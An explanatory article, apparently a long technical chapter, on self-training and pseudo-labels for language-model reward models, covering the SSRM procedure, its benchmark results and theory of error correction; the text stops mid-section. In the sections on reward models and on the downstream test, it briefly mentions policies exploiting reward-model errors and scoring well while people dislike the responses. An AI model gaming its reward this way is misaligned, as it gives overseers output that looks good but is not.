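# Self-training and pseudo-labeled data for language model reward models

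## Reward models, preference labels and self-training

In self-training, a model learns first from a small set of examples that people have labeled, then from a much larger set that it has labeled itself. Researchers have applied this method to reward models, which score a language model's response to a prompt, or pick the better of two responses, as people would. Developers usually train a reward model on a large number of human comparisons. Self-training keeps a fraction of those comparisons and fills in the rest with the reward model's own guesses. It is not obvious how a model could learn anything from guesses it could already make, and it may learn its own mistakes.

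### What a reward model does

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model responds to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A model does the scoring because this step can run through thousands or millions of batches, far more text than people could read. Because the score is a proxy for human opinion, optimization that goes too far produces responses that score well but that people do not like.

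Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses. A pair is labeled once someone has judged which response is better. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so both responses may be wrong. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but most developers reduce this rating to a binary choice before training.

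### Why human labels are costly

Published prices for human preference labels vary considerably. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per label, which covers only annotators' pay. It divides an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it bought, and uses the low end of the result. Lambert says that labels usually cost on the order of a dollar or more, with some prompts above ten dollars. Annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, was cheaper, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, but slow. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 100,000 labels take eight months to a year.

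Labeling is also a recurring expense, because preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so each new version of the language model needs new labels. Lambert says the Llama 2 developers collected data in 14 stages, and describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered over about six weeks, as a smaller one.

A human preference label is one person's opinion, and another person would quite often have given the opposite one. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labeled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons.

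### From labels to scores

The standard way to turn such labels into a scoring model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

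P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, which reads off a single number at the end of the response. Training adjusts the model so that the human labels become as probable as possible. For one labeled pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

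loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Suppose the reward model scores the first response 2.0 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers the first response. If the annotator preferred the first response, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and training makes a much larger update that pushes the two scores toward each other.

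*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. The scores therefore have no fixed zero. Adding the same constant to the scores of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and scores for different prompts can't safely be compared. Developers can check whether the model ranks unseen pairs correctly, and whether responses it gives an 82% chance of being preferred are preferred about 82% of the time.

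Some reward models, called preference models, read the prompt and both responses together and output the letter A or B, instead of scoring each response separately. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) build this kind of model in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* and use the probability that the language model gives to a letter as the strength of the preference. Such a model can favor whichever response comes first, so they shuffle the order of the responses in the training data. Comparing pairs directly lets a model represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate scores can't do because they put every set of responses into one consistent ranking.

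A generative reward model, as the term is used here, writes a critique before it gives its verdict. Papers define the term differently. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models that carry over to new tasks, applies it to models that output only the letter, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which accompanies a human-labeled dataset, reserves it for models that write a critique and derive a score from it. When a model writes a critique, its reasoning and verdict can both change from one run to the next. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes systems that sample several judgments and decide by vote.

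### The self-training loop

Self-training starts with a small seed set of human-labeled pairs, which is used to train the first reward model, and a larger unlabeled pool of prompts and responses without preference labels. A language model can generate as many responses for the pool as needed, so only the labels are scarce. A pseudo-label is a preference label that the reward model assigns to a pair in the pool and that training then treats as true. Its confidence is the probability the reward model gives to the label it chose, which is at least 50% when there are two options.

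Developers train a reward model on the seed set, then use it to label every pair in the pool. They keep the high-confidence pseudo-labels and set the others aside. They then retrain the reward model on the seed set and the pseudo-labels they kept, and repeat from the labeling step with the new model.

Each pass of labeling, selecting and retraining is called a round. The pair from the example above, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, would receive the pseudo-label "first response better" with a confidence of 0.82. It would enter the training data at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. If excluded, it may still enter in a later round if retraining widens the gap between its scores, though its label may have flipped by then. The threshold matters because training does not distinguish wrong pseudo-labels from correct ones.

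### Where the idea came from

Self-training was already an established technique when Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio gave it a mathematical footing in their 2004 paper *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. They started from the fact that unlabeled examples drop out of the likelihood when a classifier models only the probability of a label given an input. Such examples carry no information unless one assumes something about how inputs and labels are related. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed assuming that the classes are well separated, so that a good classifier should seldom be undecided.

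They measured indecision by entropy, which for two classes is highest when the classifier puts the odds at fifty-fifty (0.69) and falls to 0.06 when it is 99% sure. Their training objective, which one maximizes, is

log-likelihood of the labeled data − λ × entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled data.

The number λ sets the weight of the unlabeled data. Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out that self-training corresponds to the case λ = 1, and argued that a smaller λ gives better control.

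The gains in their experiments were modest. On artificial data with two overlapping clusters of points, averaged over 75 set-ups, the error rate was 14.9% for logistic regression and 14.1% for the entropy method. With every label known, the error rate was 10.4%, so the unlabeled examples closed a little under a fifth of the gap. They helped most where the clusters overlapped least. When the true boundary instead cut through the middle of each cluster, the unlabeled data did not help, and the tuning procedure set λ close to zero. On photographs of facial expressions, the error rate fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a change within the margin of error.

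Nine years later, a short workshop paper popularized the term "pseudo-label." Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a neural network on labeled and unlabeled images at once. For each unlabeled image, he treated the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label and recomputed it at every update of the network. He applied no confidence threshold. To limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, he instead gave them zero weight at first and raised it gradually once the network had learned something from the real labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labeled images. With 3,000, the drop was smaller, from 3.72% to 2.80%. Lee argued that his method was in effect the same as minimizing entropy, since training a network on its own top guess pushes its predictions toward certainty. The entropy of his network's predictions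 on unlabeled images did drop to about a fifth of its earlier value.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applies pseudo-labels to preferences, which, unlike digits, don't have right answers that nearly everyone agrees on. It uses simulated robots rather than language. A teacher compares two short clips of an agent's behavior, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, except that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards over its time steps. The agent's own past behavior supplies unlabeled clips without extra data collection.

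SURF adds pseudo-labeling and temporal cropping to an existing method called PEBBLE. The reward model labels pairs of unlabeled clips, and a pair enters the loss only if the model's confidence exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. Temporal cropping shortens both clips in a pair and keeps the label, on the reasoning that a teacher who prefers one clip would usually still prefer it slightly trimmed. As in Lee's method, the pseudo-labels change with every training step, so SURF has no separate rounds.

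With the same number of teacher comparisons, SURF beat PEBBLE on every task tested. On one robotic task, a few hundred comparisons gave SURF a success rate of about 100%, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE. On a window-opening task, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward with 400 comparisons, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500, according to its earlier paper. Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped when added separately on a walking task, and the advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons. Performance varied little for thresholds between 0.97 and 0.999, but it was worse at 0.95, a value common in image classification. Park and colleagues suspect that choosing between only two classes requires a stricter threshold.

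These results need care when applied to language models. The teacher in the benchmark experiments was a script that read off the true reward, so its labels were never uncertain or contradictory. Human annotators who agree 63% of the time are much noisier, and a reward model trained on a few of their labels starts the self-training loop with more errors to pass on. He et al. later applied the self-training loop with a confidence threshold to language model reward models.

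### Labels from other models

Developers short of human labels can also ask a stronger language model to label preferences. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists both humans and language models as sources of preferences. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, had a model with 8 billion parameters write pairs of responses and a different model with 32 billion judge them. The larger model judged each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority verdict became the label. Writing and labeling a pair cost between one and two cents.

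Using a stronger model to label preference pairs resembles self-training in that no person labels the pair. However, the stronger model's labels add information that the reward model lacks, including information from any human feedback used to train the stronger model, whereas self-training adds only unlabeled text after the seed set. The stronger model's labels also reflect its own preferences. Lambert describes AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias, and human data as high in noise but low in bias. In self-training, the errors in the labels are the reward model's own, and they come from its seed set and initial abilities.

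An outside judge costs only a cent or two per label, so anyone who proposes self-training has to explain why one should not use such a judge instead. Lambert thinks that training a special judge is generally unnecessary because the leading language models already do the job well, but he makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information. A small seed set of one's own labels would seem to help most on those tasks, since an outside judge has not been trained on the standard it is supposed to apply.

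"Self-training" can also refer to a language model learning from its own answers. In the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model checks its answers against a list of written principles and revises them, and the developers then train it on the revised answers. This improves the model that writes the answers. When a reward model trains itself, the responses in the pool stay fixed, and only their labels and the reward model change from round to round.

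## The basic procedure, step by step

The simplest published self-training loop for language model reward models is Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), by He and colleagues. It starts from an instruction-tuned language model and needs a seed set, an unlabeled pool, a confidence threshold and a fixed number of rounds. They used a threshold of 0.8 and ran three rounds.

### The algorithm

The reward model in SSRM is a preference model, which gives its verdict as the letter A or B. Training lowers the quantity

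loss = −log P(letter of the preferred response | prompt, response A, response B),

which is a language model's ordinary next-word loss applied to a single letter. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Train the language model on the seed set for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. This produces the first reward model.
2. Run the reward model on every pair in the pool and take the more probable letter as the pseudo-label.
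3. Keep a pair if the probability of its letter is at least 0.8. Set the other pairs aside for this round.
4. Combine the kept pairs with the whole seed set and train a reward model on the result for one epoch.
5. Return to step 2 with the new reward model until the planned number of rounds is complete.

SSRM uses hard labels, so the training set includes the predicted letter but not its probability. A pair at 0.81, just above the threshold, counts as much as a pair at 0.99 or one from the seed set.

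Step 4 rebuilds the training set from scratch each round. It always includes the seed set, but a pseudo-label from an earlier round returns only if the current reward model assigns it again with enough confidence. He et al. warn against skipping step 3, because a model that trains on all of its own pseudo-labels performs the same as before.

### Three pairs through two rounds

Three invented pairs from a pool serve as an example. In the first, a user asks how to descale a kettle. Response A gives instructions, while response B digresses into the history of tea. In the second, the user wants a sentence translated, and response B is slightly more accurate than response A. In the third, the user asks for a joke, and neither joke is very good. After training on the seed set, the reward model picks A for the kettle pair with a confidence of 0.91, B for the translation pair with 0.78, and A for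 the joke pair with 0.55.

Only the kettle pair clears the 0.8 threshold, so it joins the seed set for the first round of retraining, along with every other pair in the pool that passed. Its label is now just "A." If the reward model's confidence is accurate, about nine in every hundred pairs at this confidence level are mislabeled, but training treats all hundred labels as correct.

In the second round, the retrained model labels all three pairs again. Suppose many of the pairs added in round one favored the more accurate response, so the model now favors accurate responses with higher confidence.

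| Pair | Round 1 label | In round 1 training set? | Round 2 label | In round 2 training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | A, 0.91 | Yes | A, 0.95 | Yes |
| Translation | B, 0.78 | No | B, 0.86 | Yes |
| Joke | A, 0.55 | No | B, 0.60 | No |

The translation pair now enters the training data. The joke pair's label has flipped, but this has no effect because that pair has never been included. Pairs can also leave. If the confidence for the kettle pair had dropped to 0.75 in round two, the pair would have gone back to the pool. This happened in one of the experiments described below, where the number of pseudo-labels fell from about 231,300 in the second round to 227,700 in the third.

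### Choosing a seed set and a pool

The seed set must be good enough for the first reward model to label pairs better than chance. With two options, a model at chance gets half its pseudo-labels wrong, and its confidence doesn't help identify the correct half. He et al. name this dependence on the first model as the main limitation of SSRM. If labels are very scarce, the model may not learn enough from them to label the pool, and its errors can spread through later rounds, although the confidence threshold removes some of them.

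The number of labels needed depends on the language model. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the researchers used 175,000 labeled pairs, a quarter of their data. For Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion, they used 43,750, or one-sixteenth. They chose the smaller set because training Llama3-8B on a quarter of the data had already brought it within 2.5 percentage points of its result with every label, which left little room for improvement. This is a sensible way to study the method, but a developer who already has 175,000 labels should expect smaller gains than the Llama3-8B results show.

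The pool should cover the kinds of prompts and responses that the finished reward model will have to judge. In SSRM's main experiments, He and colleagues took a mixture of eight public preference datasets, including one for safety and one for reasoning, hid most of the labels, and used those pairs as the pool. The seed set came from the same mixture, so the two matched about as closely as possible. Someone who starts with a small hand-labeled set and generates the rest with a different language model will have a worse match.

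In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gain from self-training shrinks when unfamiliar language models wrote the unlabeled pool. Their method is a related one that fits reward models to individual users and labels single responses instead of pairs. They used simulated users, flipped a fifth of the preference labels at random to make the task harder, and varied the share of the pool written by language models that were absent from the labeled data. Training on labels alone gave an accuracy of 81.49%. Self-training added 3.21 points when the whole pool came from familiar models, 2.14 points when half came from unfamiliar models, and 0.66 points when all of it did. Even this last gain was reliably above zero over ten runs. The experiment changed only which models wrote the responses, and a pool on the wrong topics could reduce the gain further.

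### Response order, epochs and relabeling

Shuffling the order of responses, as He and colleagues do, matters more in self-training than in ordinary training. In a shuffled seed set, A and B are each correct about half the time, so training on it doesn't teach the model to favor either letter. But if the first reward model favors A, too many of its pseudo-labels will be A, and retraining will strengthen that bias. Counting the letters among the kept pairs is a quick way to check for this imbalance. Swapping the two responses in half of those pairs, and changing the letter to match, removes the imbalance from the next training set, though it does not correct any pseudo-label that was wrong because of the order.

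Each round of SSRM trains for a single epoch, because large language models tend to overfit preference data on a second pass. More recently, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules in ordinary reward model training and also got the best results from one epoch, using a 72-billion-parameter model and human preference pairs. This advice applies to training a whole language model. But Xu and colleagues keep the language model fixed, train only a small layer on top of it, and run several epochs per round.

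Relabeling the entire pool in every round lets a better reward model correct or drop the labels of a worse one, but it takes more computing time. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) criticize SSRM for this in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, since each round requires a pass over all the unlabeled data and then another training run. Going by the published counts, SSRM saves annotation but uses somewhat more computing than training once on fully labeled data. For Llama3-8B, the initial training and three rounds processed about 781,000 pairs, compared with 700,000 for one training run on the fully labeled data. That run took 128 hours of processor time on NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards, so the training in SSRM would have taken a little over 140 hours, plus three labeling passes over some 656,000 pairs. For Gemma-2B, which had a larger seed set to train on each time, the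 total was about 1.29 million pairs.

### Where each round starts

The algorithm He and colleagues printed differs from the one they ran. In the printed version, each round updates the previous round's reward model. According to the appendix, each round instead starts from the original language model, before any preference training, and trains it once on the new training set. The previous reward model only supplies the pseudo-labels.

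The two versions handle errors differently. Suppose the kettle pair got the wrong label in round one and was dropped for low confidence in round two. If training continues from the previous model, the wrong label has already changed the model's weights, and dropping the pair does not undo the change. If training restarts, the new model never trains on that label. The error can still affect the new model, but only through the labels that remain in the training set, because the previous model learned the wrong label and may have mislabeled similar pairs.

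Restarting also limits repetition. A model that continued through an initial training run and three rounds would train on the seed set four times, and on many of the pseudo-labeled pairs two or three times. He and colleagues say they restart to avoid the resulting overfitting, which the single epoch is also meant to prevent. They add that restarting allows a fair comparison with the model trained on all the labels, since that model also starts from the original language model and trains for one epoch. Xu and colleagues restart too, giving the trainable part of their reward model new random values at the beginning of every round.

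Anyone who implements SSRM from the printed algorithm will thus build a procedure with no reported results. The first reward model in the algorithm is also number 0, but labeling mistakenly begins with number 1, which does not exist yet. Presumably, the model trained on the seed set does the first labeling.

### Results on RewardBench

He and colleagues tested SSRM on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B and on PairRM, a much smaller model (0.4 billion parameters). PairRM was already a reward model, so they skipped the seed set and began by pseudo-labeling a separate dataset of 990,000 unlabeled pairs. The result shows what self-training can add to an existing reward model, but PairRM had already learned preferences from labeled data in its earlier training.

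They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct when it picks the better one, so guessing would score about 50%. Each figure below is the unweighted average of the scores for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

| Stage | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new training | 51.99 | 48.34 | 58.03 |
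| Seed set only | 68.83 | 52.44 | no seed set |
| Round 1 | 78.98 | 55.34 | 68.69 |
| Round 2 | 82.78 | 62.24 | 68.98 |
| Round 3 | 84.19 | 62.54 | 70.12 |
| All labels | 86.21 | 65.76 | not reported |

Self-training raised all three models' average scores by at least ten points, and the two that were compared with a fully labeled version scored two to three points below it. The number of labels this saves depends on how well ordinary training does with seed sets of different sizes. The changes varied by category, and PairRM got worse in one.

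The Gemma-2B model that did the first round of labeling averaged only 52.44% on RewardBench, which is close to chance, but that benchmark includes comparisons chosen for their difficulty. Self-training uses only the pairs that clear the threshold, which are the ones the model finds easiest. The first model therefore needs to label better than guessing on those pairs, and a developer would have to measure its accuracy on them using labeled pairs held back from training.

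Most of the improvement came early. Llama3-8B gained about ten points in the first round, four in the second and one and a half in the third. PairRM gained nearly all of its twelve points in the first round. Gemma-2B made its largest gain, seven points, in the second round, but gained only 0.3 points in the third, equivalent to about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. He et al. report one score per stage, without repeated runs, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

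The size of the training sets may partly explain why progress slowed. The table shows the number of pairs in each set, in thousands, and the share with pseudo-labels.

| Stage | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set only | 43.75 (0%) | 175 (0%) | no seed set |
| Round 1 | 95.15 (54%) | 310 (44%) | 153 (100%) |
| Round 2 | 290.75 (85%) | 406.3 (57%) | 198 (100%) |
| Round 3 | 351.75 (88%) | 402.7 (57%) | 281 (100%) |

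As the reward models became more confident, more of the pool cleared the threshold. For Llama3-8B, the number of pseudo-labels rose from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third. By then pseudo-labels outnumbered seed labels seven to one, so the quality of the final model depended heavily on labels no one had checked. Even so, more than half of the pool was still below the threshold at the end.

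He and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models reaching the limit of what they could learn. A simpler explanation for Gemma-2B is that its training set barely changed in size between the second and third rounds, and if it also contained mostly the same pairs, there was little new to learn from. This explanation fits PairRM less well, because its score rose by only 0.3 points in the second round even though its training set grew by 45,000 pairs.

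He et al. report the size of the combined dataset inconsistently, which affects the comparison with full labeling. They give 700,000 pairs in their description and in the Llama3-8B results, but 770,000 in the Gemma-2B results. The published conference version has the same mismatch. The smaller number is probably right, since 175,000 is exactly a quarter of 700,000 and 43,750 is exactly one-sixteenth. If the larger number were right for Gemma-2B, the fully labeled model used for comparison would have had 10% more data than the description implies, and the seed set would have been somewhat less than a quarter of the total.

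### Training a language model with the results

A reward model is useful if it helps train a better language model, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that, so He and colleagues also ran a small downstream test. Two Gemma-2B reward models, one trained on the seed set alone and one from the third round of SSRM, labeled the same response pairs. The researchers then trained a fresh Gemma-2B language model on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on preference pairs without using a reward model's scores during training. Before this, the language model had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

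GPT-4 graded the resulting models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored out of 10. The untrained language model scored 1.41. Training on labels from the seed-only reward model raised the score to 1.76, and training on labels from the SSRM reward model raised it to 2.29. The better reward model therefore produced a gain about two and a half times as large.

All three scores are very low, however, and an improvement among poor models may not carry over to good ones. No language model was trained on labels from the fully supervised reward model, so the test can't show how close SSRM came to full labeling on this measure. The test also doesn't show how an SSRM reward model would perform in reinforcement learning, where a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, because DPO uses the labels once and never uses the reward model to score new responses.

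### Later tests and variants

These results date from 2024, and all three models are small and old by 2026 standards. Newer language models may have less to gain if, like Llama3-8B, they learn most of what they need from a modest number of labels. No one seems to have tested this directly by repeating SSRM on newer models.

Lee and colleagues came closest to an independent test of SSRM when they compared it with their own method, using the same threshold of 0.8 and three rounds. They again used Llama3-8B, along with Mistral-7B and Phi-2, which are no newer. Their seed sets were far smaller, with 611 or 6,113 labeled pairs of general chat. They had a language model write one more response to each unlabeled prompt to make pairs for the pool. They judged SSRM by the language models it helped to train and did not report the accuracy of the reward models.

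The results were mixed. The closest comparison is with SimPO, which trains a language model on the labeled pairs alone. Lee and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods in all but one of the cases below. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge picks winners and a correction removes the advantage of long answers, Llama3-8B won 14.9% of comparisons when trained with SSRM on 611 labels and 14.3% when trained with SimPO. With 6,113 labels it won 15.1% and 13.0%, but SimPO used a quarter of SSRM's learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. Mistral-7B did better with SSRM on the smaller seed set (14.9% against 13.2%) and worse on the larger one (16.2% against 18.1%). On MT-Bench, SSRM trailed SimPO by about two points out of ten on both models. SSRM did better on medical questions, where it led by two to three percentage points on AlpacaEval with each of two specialized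 models, using a seed set of about 10,900 pairs. The weak results do not refute the original ones, because Lee and colleagues had an interest in their own method and a few hundred labels may be too few for the first reward model to label a pool well, but they suggest that the gains depend on the size of the seed set and on the data.

Other researchers have varied this loop. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar cycle in which a reward model labels data and then trains on it. *ConsistRM* (2026) adapts self-training to generative reward models and builds pseudo-labels from the agreement between a model's current and earlier judgments. Xu and colleagues use a more recent reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, to turn each response into a list of numbers, which the small trainable layer takes as input. With this setup, self-training improved accuracy on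 real users' preferences in summarization and chatbot conversations, but they did not compare their method with SSRM because SSRM learns one set of preferences for everyone.

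## Why a model can learn from its own labels, and when it cannot

A pseudo-label depends only on the response pair and the reward model that labeled it, so it adds no evidence about human preferences beyond what the model already had. But the pool also contains text that the model has never trained on, and this text shows which features of responses tend to occur together. Retraining can use that information, and whether this makes the model better or worse depends largely on where the errors in the pseudo-labels fall.

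### What one pseudo-label does

The effect of a single label follows from the loss. Write d for the score gap r₁ − r₂, and p = σ(d) for the predicted probability that the first response is better. Let q be the target, which is 1 if the label favors the first response and 0 if it favors the second. A soft label, which records a probability instead of a verdict, puts q somewhere in between. The loss is then

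loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which for q = 1 or q = 0 is the ordinary pairwise loss. Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope of p with respect to d is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

slope of the loss with respect to d = p − q.

Training moves d in the direction opposite to the slope, by an amount proportional to q − p. The same formula holds for a preference model that answers A or B, as long as it puts nearly all its probability on those two letters.

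If the model's own probability serves as a soft label, then q = p and the slope is zero, so the pair has no effect. A hard label rounds the probability of the response the model favors up to 1. When the model favors the first response, the slope is p − 1, which is always negative, so training widens the existing gap.

| Predicted p | Label | Target q | Slope p − q | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
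| 0.6 | Own soft label | 0.6 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | Own hard label | 1 | −0.4 | Widens |
| 0.9 | Own soft label | 0.9 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | Own hard label | 1 | −0.1 | Widens slightly |
| 0.9 | Human prefers the second | 0 | 0.9 | Narrows sharply |

A step of size 1 applied directly to d would raise the prediction of 0.6 to 0.69, but the prediction of 0.9 only to 0.91. The most confident pairs therefore change d least, and those are the pairs a confidence threshold selects. At a threshold of 0.8, no selected pair has a slope larger than 0.2 in size. A human label that contradicts a confident prediction gives a slope several times larger, with the opposite sign. A pseudo-label can never do this on its own pair, because it always agrees with the prediction it came from.

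### Where an improvement can come from

The calculation above covers one pair and the model that labeled it. It leaves out two things that happen in practice.

SSRM retrains from the original language model, which has not yet learned the preferences in the labels. If training continued from the reward model that gave the kettle pair a confidence of 0.91, the slope of the loss would be −0.09. For a fresh model that starts undecided at 0.5, the slope is −0.5, more than five times as steep. The fresh model also trains on far more pairs than the seed set contains.

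The other is that the model scores every pair with the same weights, so an update for one pair changes the scores of others. Suppose a reward model has learned from the seed set that instructions beat digressions, but the set was too small for it to learn that the steps should be in the right order. Most of its confident pseudo-labels will be on pairs where one response gives instructions and the other digresses. If the responses in the pool that give instructions also tend to have their steps in order, a model retrained on thousands of these pairs can learn from that correlation that order matters. It can then judge a pair in which both responses give instructions but only one has them in order, which the first model could not do.

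Retraining will teach the new model any other trait the winning responses share. If they are usually longer, it may learn to prefer longer responses.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) demonstrated this kind of carry-over in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with a very crude labeler. Their rule called a movie review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible," negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. They trained a simple classifier on the rule's labels, using numerical summaries of each review from a pretrained language model. Among the reviews the rule had labeled, the rule got 11% of the negative ones wrong and the classifier got 4% wrong. The classifier did not correct the rule's errors in the same way on positive reviews, where the rule got 33% wrong and the classifier 35%. Among the reviews the rule had left unlabeled, the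 classifier got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, compared with about 50% for guessing. The classifier's figures are from the worst of five training runs.

The kind of classifier matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible." It would then match every label, including the wrong ones, and be useless on reviews without those words. A retrained model improves on its labeler only if it cannot reproduce the labeler's mistakes without making other errors. This condition is harder to meet in self-training than in the movie review example, because the new reward model has the same design as the old one and could in principle copy it exactly. Training for a single epoch probably makes an exact copy less likely.

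### Does using every pseudo-label change nothing?

He et al. claim that training on every pseudo-label changes nothing, citing a 2006 textbook rather than an experiment. The claim holds if the new model exactly imitates the labeling model, since two models that give the same answer to every pair have the same accuracy. It also holds if training continues from the labeling model on its own soft labels, because the gradient is then zero. But SSRM uses hard labels, a fresh model, one epoch and a seed set of human labels, and this combination isn't guaranteed to reproduce the labeling model.

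In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a dataset in which some labels were wrong, replaced every label with the classifier's prediction, and trained again without discarding any examples. In an artificial problem with two well-separated classes, this raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When the classes were close together, accuracy did not improve.

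Das and colleagues' proof covers a simple case. Each example is a list of d numbers with a true label of +1 or −1, and each label is flipped independently with probability f. The classifier multiplies each example by its noisy label and averages the results. The random flips partly cancel in the average, and with enough examples the classifier's predictions are more accurate than the labels it trained on. A second classifier trained on those predictions therefore averages over more accurate labels. Das and colleagues prove that the second classifier is better than the first if f is close enough to one half and the number of examples lies, ignoring constants and logarithms, between d/(1 − 2f)² and d²/(1 − 2f)². They suspect the upper limit comes from their method of proof. The benefit grows with the noise and with the distance between the classes.

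Real images gave the same result on a smaller scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they randomized the labels until only 33% were correct. The first model reached a test accuracy of 57.8%. Retraining on all of its predictions raised this to 60.1%, compared with 63.8% when retraining used only the examples where the prediction matched the given label. On DomainNet, a larger image collection, the corresponding figures were 23.6%, 29.2% and 36.3%. Retraining on everything helped, but selection helped more, which supports the advice of He and colleagues.

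In these experiments, unlike in SSRM, the classifier relabeled examples that already had noisy labels, and the noise was random by design. Human preference labels are noisy too. If annotators erred independently about a shared right answer, the 63% agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data would mean that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. But annotators may also make the same mistakes, for instance by favoring whichever answer looks more thorough, and averaging doesn't cancel shared errors.

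### The expansion condition

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known theory of when self-training corrects errors. The theory covers classification in general. For preference pairs, the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better."

The theory needs a notion of similarity. Two inputs are neighbors if a small change to each can produce the same input. For images, a small change might be a slight crop. For text, Lang and colleagues use paraphrases. Wei and colleagues then make three assumptions:

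- The labeling model is wrong on fewer than a third of the examples in each class.
- Small changes to an input almost never change its true label. The share of inputs for which they can is at most μ. This is called separation.
- Any group of examples from one class, up to the size of the labeling model's largest share of errors in a class, has a neighborhood at least c times as large as the group itself, where c is greater than 3. This is called expansion.

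The retrained model must also minimize a particular objective, a weighted sum of two quantities. One is how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and the other is how often a small change to an input changes its answer. Under these conditions,

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

The value of c can be at most 1 divided by the labeling model's error rate in its worst class. Suppose the labeling model is wrong on 20% of each class, c is 5 and μ is 1%. The new error is then at most 10% + 2.5% = 12.5%. If c were 3, the first factor would equal 1 and the bound would be no lower than the labeling model's own error, so the theorem requires c to be greater than 3.

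The proof works by counting disagreements. Suppose the labeling model gets the kettle pair wrong but gets five paraphrases of it right. The retrained model is penalized unless it treats all six alike. Copying the mistake to all six would contradict five pseudo-labels, while correcting it contradicts only one, so the best model under the objective corrects the mistake even though no one has told it the right answer. In general, this works when every sizable group of mislabeled examples is outnumbered by its correctly labeled neighbors. The neighbors don't have to be in the pool, because expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur, and a neural network can extend what it learns to inputs it has not seen.

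If the labeling model gets the kettle pair and all five paraphrases wrong, a model trained on its labels must contradict six pseudo-labels to correct the mistake and none to copy it. The same objective that removes an isolated error therefore preserves a consistent one.

### Random errors and a preference for length

Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore benefit very differently from training on their own labels. Suppose one model labels 80% of a pool correctly, its errors are scattered at random, and the pool contains nine paraphrases of each pair. The chance that five or more of the nine have the wrong label is about 2%, so a retrained model that followed the majority would cut the error rate from 20% to about 2%.

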